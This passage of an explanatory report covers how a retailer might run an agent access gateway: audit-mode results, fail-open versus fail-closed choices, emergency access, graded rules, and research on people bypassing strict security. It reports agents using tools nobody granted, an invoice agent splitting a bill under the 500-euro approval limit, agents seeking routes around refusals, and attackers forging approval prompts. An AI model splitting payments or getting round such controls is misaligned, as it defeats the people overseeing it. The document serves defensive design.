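| 96 | The refund agent called an outside currency tool | The agent found the tool by itself | Refuse the calls |
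| 40 | Invoice-payer ran with an edited prompt | A developer didn't register the new version | Review the new version or restore the old one |
| 12 | Invoice-payer made a second payment that took an invoice above 500 euros | The agent split the bill | Hold such payments for approval |

The archive address and the logging service account for 1,052 of the requests, or 88%, and both result from errors in the registry. If the retailer had enforced its rules from the first day, most of the refusals would have stopped legitimate work. But the 12 split payments matter more than the 840 calls to the archive, so the number of requests is a poor guide to their importance.

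To tell an error from a violation, the retailer has to ask whether a reviewer would have approved the request if it had been on the registration form. Adding everything in the report to the records would empty the report, but it would also approve the currency tool and, if an intruder already controlled one of the agents, the intruder's destinations.

The audit-mode report can't be used to predict exactly what enforcement will do. In audit mode, an agent gets what it asked for and continues, but an agent that is refused may retry or look for another route. The report also omits the marketing team's agent, which never calls the gateway.

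### When to start enforcing

AWS customers can test a single policy while the others stay in force. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a count of the requests whose outcome the trial policy would have changed. If the count stays at zero, enforcing the policy won't block current traffic. In the setup Google Cloud describes, the dry run covers access decisions for the whole gateway.

A count of zero can also mean that the policy doesn't work. If someone wrote the payment limit as 50,000 euros instead of 500, the policy would probably never affect a payment. The retailer should send a test payment that the policy ought to refuse and check that the count goes up. AWS compares each trial policy with the policies in force but not with other trial policies, so the result may change if the retailer enforces several at once.

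The trial also has to last long enough to include unusual work. In Google's tutorial, which only demonstrates the setting, the user asks an agent two questions, checks the log and turns on enforcement. JFrog's *Estimate Policy Impact Using Dry Run*, which is about blocking software packages, recommends one to two weeks. Two weeks in the middle of a month would miss invoice-payer's month-end invoices, and most trials would miss the 5,000-euro invoice that the supplier sends each December. To cover that invoice, the retailer could run last December's invoices through a test copy of its systems.

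Before it starts enforcing, the retailer should be able to confirm that:

- every group of requests in the report has a known cause and a remedy;
- a full billing month has passed without new errors in the registry;
- test requests that break each important rule show up in the report;
- someone who can correct a record is on call, and corrections take effect within minutes;
- staff have rehearsed a registry outage and the use of emergency access.

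### How audit mode becomes permanent

Whoever turns on enforcement will be blamed if supplier payments stop, but nobody in particular will be blamed for leaving the gateway in audit mode. New agents also keep adding entries to the report, so a team that waits for an empty report may never turn on enforcement. Meanwhile, the records get worse because an agent works just as well with a wrong record as with a correct one, and this makes enforcement look riskier every month.

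The gateway appears to be working because it has policies, a dashboard and a log of decisions. A manager who reads "denied" in the log may assume that the request failed.

The retailer can avoid this by setting an end date for each agent's trial. Enforcement would start on that date unless a named person extended the trial and gave a reason. New agents can run their trial in a test copy and start in production with enforcement on, since no work depends on them yet. If the unregistered test agent's request gets through the gateway, somebody has left audit mode on or written a policy that is too broad.

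Nobody appears to have published figures on how many gateways stay in audit mode. The incentives suggest that it is common.

### Failing closed and failing open

A gateway that enforces its rules also needs a rule for requests it can't decide, for example because the registry is down. It can either refuse them (fail closed) or let them through (fail open).

Kubernetes has offered this choice for years. Before it creates or changes something in a cluster, it can check the request with a separate program called an admission webhook. If the webhook crashes or takes too long, Kubernetes rejects the request when a setting is Fail and admits it when the setting is Ignore. Fail is the default, according to Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices*.

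The same guidance recommends Ignore for webhooks that modify requests, followed by a check that the result complies with policy. Failing open is safer when another check comes afterwards, so the retailer would take less risk by failing open if the payment system had its own 500-euro limit. KEDA, a tool that adds and removes running copies of programs as demand changes, uses Ignore by default in the version described in its *Admission Webhooks* page. An outage of its webhooks therefore doesn't stop customers from changing their settings.

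A webhook that fails closed can block its own repair. *Lesson in Kubelings*, a training course from iximiuz Labs, retells an outage in which a webhook blocked changes to a cluster, including those that would have restarted the webhook. *Failing Closed*, from the makers of the open-source policy engine Open Policy Agent, describes a similar loop in which the webhook needs another machine to run on, but the cluster can't add one without the webhook's approval.

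Administrators can normally break the loop by deleting the webhook's configuration, because Kubernetes doesn't send that change to webhooks for approval. Open Policy Agent warns that software which automatically restores the configuration could interfere. The retailer would create a similar loop if it used an agent to restart failed servers and that agent needed the gateway's permission to restart the gateway. Staff need a way to repair the gateway and the registry without relying on either.

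A team can easily leave a gateway failing open by mistake. In the disc jockey tutorial, Google's access check fails open during the dry run and closed afterwards, so the user has to change two settings when enforcement starts. A longer tutorial, Google's *Governing agentic workloads with Agent Gateway on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, also begins with a dry run. In its sample settings, the access check and the content screening both fail open, with a time limit of one second. If a team copied those settings and turned off only the dry run, its gateway would refuse unauthorised requests unless the check took more than a second. An attacker who could slow the check could get any request through.

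### What 99.9% availability means

A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so a gateway that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 of them. If every request also needs a separate registry with the same availability, both are working for

0.999 × 0.999 = 0.998001

of the month, and agents stop for about 86 minutes. Each further dependency adds about as much again. Muruaga's design refuses any action for which it can't record evidence, so an evidence store with the same availability would bring the total to about 129 minutes.

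The multiplication is valid only if the services fail independently. If the gateway and the registry share a data centre and usually fail together, the total will be closer to 43 minutes. Running two copies of the gateway helps when a machine fails, but a bad configuration update can still take down both.

The retailer can choose to fail open for only part of this time, when the gateway is running but a service it consults isn't. If production accepts agents' requests only from the gateway, those requests all stop when the gateway itself is down, whatever its settings.

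Caching records for 60 seconds does little to help the gateway through a 43-minute registry outage. The gateway could instead keep using its last copy of each record for up to an hour when it can't reach the registry. The figures below assume that no registry outage lasts longer than an hour and that the two services are never down at the same time.

| What the gateway does while the registry is down | Reads stop for | Payments stop for | What the retailer gives up |
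|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 86 minutes | 86 minutes | All agents' work during registry outages |
| Uses the last copies for reads and refuses payments | 43 minutes | 86 minutes | A suspended agent may keep reading for up to an hour |
| Uses the last copies for everything | 43 minutes | 43 minutes | A suspended agent may keep paying for up to an hour |
| Allows everything | 43 minutes | 43 minutes | Unregistered agents can act too |

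Allowing everything is hard to justify, because using the last copied records keeps existing agents running for just as long while the gateway still blocks any agent without a record. The gateway would block a legitimate agent only if it hadn't yet copied that agent's record.

If the gateway used old copies of registry records for an hour, a suspended invoice-paying agent could make 7,200 calls. The retailer can limit this by keeping a short list of blocked agents on the gateway, where staff can edit it while the registry is down.

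Delaying payments but allowing reads lets most calls continue during a registry outage. If 10 of invoice-payer's 120 calls a minute are payments and the rest are reads, a 43.2-minute outage delays 432 payments while 4,752 reads go ahead. But some reads do lasting harm, since nobody can recall supplier bank details once they leak. Those reads should follow the rule for payments.

The gateway also shouldn't automatically release delayed payments when the registry returns, because staff may have paid some of the invoices by hand. Bhadane and colleagues describe a similar problem with an AI agent that approves an insurance claim for 4,800 dollars, just below the 5,000-dollar threshold for review by a senior employee. Before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to 7,200 dollars. Their system withdraws the permission to pay and sends the claim for review.

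In a scripted replay of 42 cases, the system found 15 approvals that later events had invalidated. It stopped 14 of the approved actions in time and compensated for the other, which had already taken effect. The researchers wrote the policies and the order of events themselves and don't claim the result shows how well the system would work in production.

### Emergency access

Some work can't wait for an outage to end or for someone to correct a record. Engineers call emergency access for such work "break-glass", after fire alarms behind a pane of glass.

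Google's Binary Authorization, a service that checks software before Google's cloud runs it, offers a precedent. On Kubernetes, an engineer can add a break-glass label to a program's deployment settings. The program then starts even if it would fail the check, and Google's audit log records the override. This is quick, which matters during an outage, but someone still has to read the log. The label also stays in the settings until someone removes it, so later versions of the program can skip the check too.

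An agent needs tighter limits because it can act hundreds of times before anyone reads a log. At 10 payments a minute of up to 500 euros each, an hour of unrestricted access could cost the retailer 300,000 euros. The retailer should first check whether a person can do the urgent work. If one supplier must be paid today, a finance employee can pay it through the bank's website without giving any agent extra access.

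If no one but the agent can do the work in time, its owner could ask for access and an on-call security engineer could grant it, so that neither can act alone. They need to be able to do this when the gateway, the registry and the company's usual sign-in service are down. The grant should name one agent and one tool, cap the total at, say, 20,000 euros, and expire automatically after an hour, or earlier if the reason for it ends. For example, if the registry recovers after ten minutes, invoice-payer's emergency access should end then.

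The log should record who requested access, who approved it, the reason and every action the agent took. It should be stored on a system that neither the agent nor the gateway can alter. Someone who took no part in the decision should review the log the next working day. The reviewer can run the logged requests against the gateway's policies in a test copy to list the ones the gateway would have refused.

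Emergency access usually becomes a standing exception through renewals. Suppose the bank changes its address and invoice-payer's record still lists the old one. The owner gets an hour's access on Monday and again on Tuesday, because a correction takes three days to approve. By Friday, someone has written a script that requests access every morning. The retailer could allow one renewal and then require the owner to correct the record or stop the agent. It should also speed up corrections so that owners don't keep needing emergency access.

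Microsoft's *Pilot a New Policy*, guidance for a tool that installs software packages, recommends collecting violations, then fixing them or granting exceptions, and only then blocking. Exceptions granted during the trial period need expiry dates too, because one granted just to clear the list of violations could otherwise last for years.

### Setting strictness by consequence

Bhadane and colleagues have an organisation declare whether each type of action is reversible, compensable (meaning that someone can make up for its effects) or irreversible. Doubt about a reversible action may lead only to monitoring, while the same doubt about an irreversible one can send it to a person. The retailer could use the same classes for all three settings:

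| Setting | Reversible, such as editing a purchase order | Compensable, such as refunding a customer | Irreversible, such as paying an outside account or sending customer data to another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit mode | A month on live requests | Two weeks on live requests, with a daily review | In a test copy only |
| Registry outage | Use the last copy of the record for up to an hour | Use the last copy for up to five minutes | Refuse |
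| Emergency access | The owner alone, for up to a day | Two people, for up to four hours | Two people, for up to an hour, with a cap on the total |

Irreversible actions get no live trial because audit mode records violations without blocking them. If invoice-payer paid a fake invoice during its trial, the report would list the payment as one the gateway would have refused, but the money would already have been sent.

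The main argument for grading is that strict controls reduce how much useful work agents complete. In Muruaga's tests in four simulated settings, a set of controls cut data theft by compromised agents from 75–100% of attempts to zero. Across 949 task-attack combinations, it also lowered the agents' success at their legitimate tasks by 8.6 percentage points in one configuration and 13.9 in another. A company might accept that loss to protect customer data, but not to protect draft product descriptions.

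Grading depends on classifying every action correctly, but a team that wants its agent to keep working during outages has a reason to call an action reversible. The retailer can treat unclassified actions as irreversible and have someone outside the team approve any lower classification. These approvals take time, and grading also gives staff nine combinations to configure and test instead of three.

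Classifying actions one at a time also misses how they affect each other. Editing a purchase order is easy to undo, but the retailer checks invoices against purchase orders to catch fakes. An attacker who controlled a suspended agent could edit an order during a registry outage, and a matching fake invoice would pass the check once payments resumed. The retailer could move purchase order edits to the strictest class, but only if it noticed the connection.

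Bhadane and colleagues' replay didn't compare graded rules with uniform ones, so the case for graded rules rests on reasoning rather than measurement. A company with only a few agents might do better to refuse every request during an outage and accept the 86 minutes.

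## When strict rules lead people to avoid the gateway

A stricter gateway stops more unwanted actions by the agents that use it, but it gives people more reason to run their agents outside it. If enough people do that, the company is less safe than it was under looser rules.

Suppose the retailer takes two weeks to approve a record. The purchasing team has built an agent that chases late deliveries and wants it running before a sale that starts on Monday. Someone on the team has a login for the order system, so the agent uses that login and bypasses the gateway. The gateway then neither checks nor logs what the agent does, and nobody can stop the agent by suspending its record, because it has none. Wrong refusals can also lead people to avoid the gateway. If it blocks a registered agent three times in a week because of errors in the agent's record, the owner may decide that registering the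 agent was a mistake.

The security team might mistake this avoidance for success. When an agent stops using the gateway, its blocked requests no longer appear in the log, so the number of recorded violations falls after the rules get stricter.

Teams might also complain but register anyway, or give up on the agent. The argument depends on how often people bypass security rules that get in their way. Researchers were studying that question long before companies had agents.

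### What people do when security slows them down

For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the costs and benefits they saw for the company as well as those for themselves, including personal costs they only expected. The researchers concluded that a company should manage its employees' compliance like a financial budget, because running out of compliance limits how well any security measure can work.

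*Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides on the same idea, adds that the perceived burden matters more than the measurable one, and that burden accumulates across tasks. If that is right, the retailer can't judge the burden of registration by timing the form. Ten minutes may be too much for a developer who has already spent the morning on password resets. The slides also distinguish between being delayed and having to start again, so a refusal near the end of a long task will probably annoy an agent's owner more than one at the beginning.

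Six years later, *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed a larger set of data, 118 interviews with employees of one multinational company. Most of them cared about security, and 108 said they took active steps to protect the information they handled, but many still worked around the rules. Security measures slowed the main work of 47 participants, and 38 said slow IT support sometimes forced them to find their own solutions. Security had blocked a task entirely for 53, and 43 had responded with unapproved methods, such as asking a sender to change a file's extension to get it past the company's filter.

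Thirteen participants mentioned employees using colleagues' logins because their own access took too long. One described a new team member who got his access about four months late, when he was about to leave. Using a colleague's login is much like an agent using an employee's password, since in both cases the log records the wrong user.

The researchers call these practices "shadow security", because the employees were often trying to be secure in ways that the security department couldn't see. Managers often went along with them. The participants were volunteers from a single company, so the counts don't show how common workarounds are elsewhere. The researchers also didn't compare strict departments with lenient ones, and the argument about gateways depends on that comparison.

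Research on unapproved AI use has found similar behaviour. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing their use. They treat this as mainly chatbot use, and the figures don't show whether it was more common at stricter employers. They also cite a model in which prohibiting unapproved AI left the risk close to its baseline, but such a model's results depend on its builders' assumptions about how people react to a ban.

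Some people ignore bans. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision software professionals, found secret use among the eight participants whose employers prohibited generative AI. One participant, who sometimes has colleagues reporting to them, had knowingly ignored such use several times. The group is small, and its members may have had more to lose from a ban than most employees.

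The most direct evidence on how a rule's strictness affects openness comes from a study of freelancers. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 145 clients and collected the AI policies they had written. They then showed 100 freelancers policies from five categories, including a ban, and asked what they would do. Freelancers were more willing to volunteer that they had used AI when the policy encouraged AI use. But clients more often demanded disclosure when their policy discouraged or prohibited AI, which is where freelancers were less willing to volunteer it.

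The freelancers reported what they intended to do, and their next job depends on a client's review, so employees may behave differently. Still, the studies together make it likely that stricter rules cause some avoidance. None of them gives an avoidance rate that the retailer could apply to its gateway.

### From people to agents

People usually decide whether an agent goes through the gateway, so these findings apply fairly well to the teams that build and own agents. The consequences are larger, though, because an agent can make 120 calls a minute all night, while an employee with a borrowed login can do only one person's work. Canale and Soulis argue that agents make new tools nearly free to build, so a team that can't wait for approval may have an alternative working the same day.

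The findings apply much less well to agents, because they don't resent a slow process or lose patience with it. An agent may still look for another way to finish a task after a refusal, and Kaptein and colleagues warn that constraints can push agents onto paths that nobody anticipated. In March 2026 they thought it reasonable to assume that current agents don't plan ways around their controls, though they called the assumption fragile. The July incident at OpenAI makes that assumption harder to rely on for capable models, even though the incident happened during hacking tests.

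Another difference is that the employees in the 2014 study often tried to limit the damage when they broke a rule. One used an unencrypted memory stick and then deleted the files from it, which isn't very secure but shows some care. An agent that bypasses the gateway will take similar care only if its training or instructions lead it to.

Friendlier procedures may therefore persuade a developer to register an agent, but they won't stop an agent that is looking for a way around a refusal. The retailer has to close the other routes to stop such an agent.

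### A budget for violations

Kaptein and colleagues describe the goal of governing agents as getting as much useful work as possible while keeping violations within a budget:

max E[Σ u] subject to E[Σ v_T] ≤ B

Here u is the value of a task, v_T is the violation score at the task's last step, and B is the risk budget. The sums cover the tasks of all the organisation's active agents, and E is the expected value. If B is 0.1, the organisation accepts an average of 0.1 rule-breaking tasks at any moment.

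A gateway that blocks everything scores zero on both sums. It stays within any budget, but it is the worst way to meet the constraint because it produces no useful work. How much a gateway refuses is therefore a poor measure of how well it works.

The retailer could misuse the formula by counting only the agents that use its gateway. Suppose 50 agents each contribute 0.002 expected violations, for a total of 0.1, which is exactly the budget. The retailer tightens its rules, and 15 agents leave the gateway. The remaining 35 contribute 0.001 each, or 0.035 in total, so the retailer appears to be well within budget. But if each of the 15 agents outside the gateway contributes 0.02, the real total is 0.335, more than three times the budget.

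The retailer should therefore add at least a rough estimate for agents it can't see. Otherwise it could meet its target by driving agents away from the gateway.

### A model of the trade-off

A simple model can show how avoidance of the gateway might outweigh the benefit of stricter rules. The numbers are invented for illustration, and the units are arbitrary.

Loss per agent = (1 − b) × harm inside + b × harm outside + cost of friction

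The share of agents that avoid the gateway is b. "Harm inside" is the expected harm from an agent that uses the gateway, and "harm outside" is the expected harm from one that doesn't. Harm outside is 40 throughout. Friction includes waiting for registration, correcting records and dealing with wrong refusals.

| Rules | Share avoiding the gateway (b) | Harm inside | Friction | Loss per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
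| Loose | 5% | 10 | 1 | 12.5 |
| Medium | 10% | 4 | 2 | 9.6 |
| Strict | 30% | 2 | 4 | 17.4 |
| Strict, with other routes closed | 5% | 2 | 4 | 7.9 |

The strict rules cut harm from agents inside the gateway to a fifth of its level under loose rules, yet they produce the highest loss, 17.4 units. Agents outside the gateway account for 12 of those units. With the other routes closed, the strict rules give the lowest loss in the table.

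The result depends heavily on b. If the retailer keeps the other routes open, strict rules beat medium ones only if fewer than about 9.5% of agents avoid the gateway. The harm done by each agent outside the gateway affects this ranking much less. At the avoidance rates in the table, medium rules do better than strict ones as long as that harm is greater than 1, which it surely is if an agent inside the gateway does 2 or more.

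The table leaves out medium rules with other routes closed. If closing the routes also kept avoidance at 5% under medium rules, the loss would be 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 40 + 2 = 7.8, slightly less than the 7.9 for strict rules. Most of the improvement in the last row therefore comes from closing the routes. Once they are closed, moving from medium to strict rules prevents 1.9 units of harm but adds 2 units of friction.

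The model also includes no downside to closing the routes. If the downside were more than 1.7 units per agent, strict rules with closed routes would do worse than medium rules with open ones.

None of the workplace studies measured any of these inputs for an agent gateway. Friction is the easiest to estimate, because the retailer can record how long registration takes and how many refusals turn out to be mistakes. The retailer could estimate how a stricter rule affects b by introducing it in half its departments and searching all of them for unregistered agents two months later. Harm outside the gateway is the hardest to estimate, because serious losses are rare and the agents that leave may not be typical, since teams whose agents would fail a review have the most reason to avoid it.

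The model is also a snapshot, while agents outside the gateway may multiply. Canale and Soulis describe how the number of unapproved tools, X, could change from one month to the next:

X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) X(t) + ρA(t)

The company retires a share δ of the tools each month. A share φ of the tools are agentic, meaning they can act and build things themselves, and each of these creates σ new tools a month. Each of the A employees using unapproved agents creates ρ tools a month. If σφ is larger than δ, the number of tools grows exponentially.

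In their illustration σφ is 0.10, so if the company retires 5% of the tools each month, the existing stock grows by 5% a month even if no one builds more. Retiring 15% stops the exponential growth but still leaves about 10 unapproved tools per employee. The company can't deliberately retire a tool it hasn't found, so rules that lead people to hide agents would also lower the retirement rate δ. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ, so runaway growth is only a possibility.

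### Do closed routes make goodwill unnecessary?

A security engineer could object that the retailer shouldn't need anyone's goodwill. If the payment system accepts agents' requests only from the gateway, a purchasing team that dislikes the gateway can't bypass it with an unregistered agent. On this view, teams can avoid the gateway only because the retailer has left other routes open, and it should close them instead of weakening its rules. Kirlappos and colleagues partly agree. They accept that rigid technical controls may prevent workarounds, but warn that such controls cause disgruntlement.

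This argument is strong for payments, which go through one system with few legitimate callers, but weaker for information. Employees can read orders and customer files because their jobs require it, so they can also copy them. If the gateway refuses an agent access to customer complaints, an employee can download them as a spreadsheet and give it to an agent on a personal account. The retailer's log would show an ordinary download by an employee.

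People can also avoid the rules without leaving the gateway. A team that dreads another two-week wait might request far more tools than its agent needs, or register one general-purpose agent and use it for twenty jobs. Every request would go through the gateway and match a record, so the model would count this as more harm inside the gateway, not as avoidance. If that harm rose from 2 to 4 under strict rules with closed routes, the loss would rise from 7.9 to 9.8, slightly above the loss under medium rules with open routes.

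A closed system also needs people to report when a record is wrong or an agent is behaving oddly. In the 2014 study, eight participants felt that the company ignored the security concerns employees raised. People who expect to be ignored are likely to stop reporting problems.

Canale and Soulis take nearly the opposite position to the engineer. Their detector for unapproved agents on laptops shows the user a notice to acknowledge and never blocks anything, partly because they believe that blocking without visibility pushes people to use agents in ways that are harder to see. They tested the detector on synthetic agents, so they have no evidence on whether a notice changes what employees do. A notice would also be far too weak for an agent that can pay invoices, because the money could be gone before anyone read the notice.

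The retailer should close the routes to its payment system that bypass the gateway, even if people object. It can't close every such route for low-risk reading, so there it has more to gain from making the gateway convenient.

### Making registration faster

None of these studies tested whether a faster or easier-to-use gateway reduces avoidance, so the case for these remedies depends on the reasons people gave for their workarounds. Slow access was one of the most common reasons, so shortening registration is the obvious first step.

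The retailer could give a new agent a limited registry record within minutes. The record might let the agent read low-sensitivity data for 30 days, but not change anything or contact outside addresses. The purchasing team could then have its agent list late deliveries by Monday, and employees would send the reminders themselves until a reviewer approved the email tool. The retailer would have the name of the agent's owner and a log of the agent's activity.

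The conditions for automatic approval need to be precise. Hwang and colleagues found that freelancers and clients often disagreed about what counted as a "minor" use of AI. Freelancers consistently put drafting emails in that category, while clients considered emails to customers a major task. If the retailer offered instant approval for "low-risk agents", people would interpret the phrase to get their own agents approved. A list of permitted tools and data labels leaves less room for interpretation.

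Automatic approval can also apply to single actions. Errico describes a class of actions that the system denies by default but permits when the context clearly supports them. His example is an agent that tries to delete database records after its user asked it to "clean up my test data". The gateway has to get that request from the user. If it took the request from the agent or a document the agent had read, an attacker could supply the context that justifies the deletion. The gateway should also confirm that the records are test data.

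Twenty agents that each read one harmless table might together collect enough data to identify every customer, so the retailer should limit how many instant records one team can hold and review those records as a group.

### Explaining refusals

A refusal is less frustrating if the agent's owner knows how to fix it. An owner who sees only "Access denied" has to work out what is wrong, and copying a key to get around the gateway may look quicker. A better message would name the missing entry, link to a form that already contains the proposed correction, and give the usual waiting time. It should also let the owner report a wrong refusal to a named person who will answer.

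The agent should sometimes get less detail than its owner. Kaptein and colleagues suggest the gateway can steer an agent by adding a hint about the rules to its context, which would help an agent that had chosen the wrong tool by mistake. But a hint about the 500-euro limit could lead an agent to split its bills to stay under the limit, especially if an attacker controls the agent. For limits that an agent could get around, the retailer could send the agent a short reason code and give the owner the full explanation.

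### Approval fatigue

Making a gateway stricter by requiring human approval for more actions may overload the reviewers. Errico warns that agents can carry out hundreds of actions a minute, and that overloaded reviewers either approve without reading or abandon the task. He cites other research for this and has no data of his own. Kaptein and colleagues make the same argument, also without measurements, so the effect is plausible but its size is unknown.

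Suppose the gateway holds 200 payments a day for one manager to approve. Checking each invoice properly takes two minutes, or 6 hours and 40 minutes in total. The manager has other work and soon spends only ten seconds on each, or about 33 minutes in total. That leaves time for little more than a glance at the amount. The retailer still has a record of 200 human approvals, but the manager properly checked few of the invoices.

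Now suppose the gateway automatically releases a payment if the supplier is known, the bank details haven't changed, the invoice matches a purchase order and a delivery, and the amount is below a fixed ceiling. If 180 of the 200 payments qualify, the manager can spend two minutes on each of the other 20 and finish in 40 minutes, about as long as it took to glance at all 200. The manager's time then goes to the payments most likely to be wrong. Nobody looks at the 180, so a fraud that meets every condition would get through, though the manager would probably have missed it in a ten-second glance too.

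Attackers can also exploit approval prompts. Errico cites research in which attackers forged approval requests or showed the reviewer a different action from the one that would run. Kaptein and colleagues add that an attacker can lead an agent to the approval stage through a series of steps that each look harmless. The reviewer therefore needs to see the relevant history as well as the final payment. This information should be brief, because a reviewer under time pressure may approve a long request without reading it carefully.

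The retailer could test whether its reviewers are paying attention by adding a fake invoice to the manager's queue every week, with the payment disabled, and recording how often the manager refuses it. If the manager approves most of the fakes, adding more prompts is unlikely to help.
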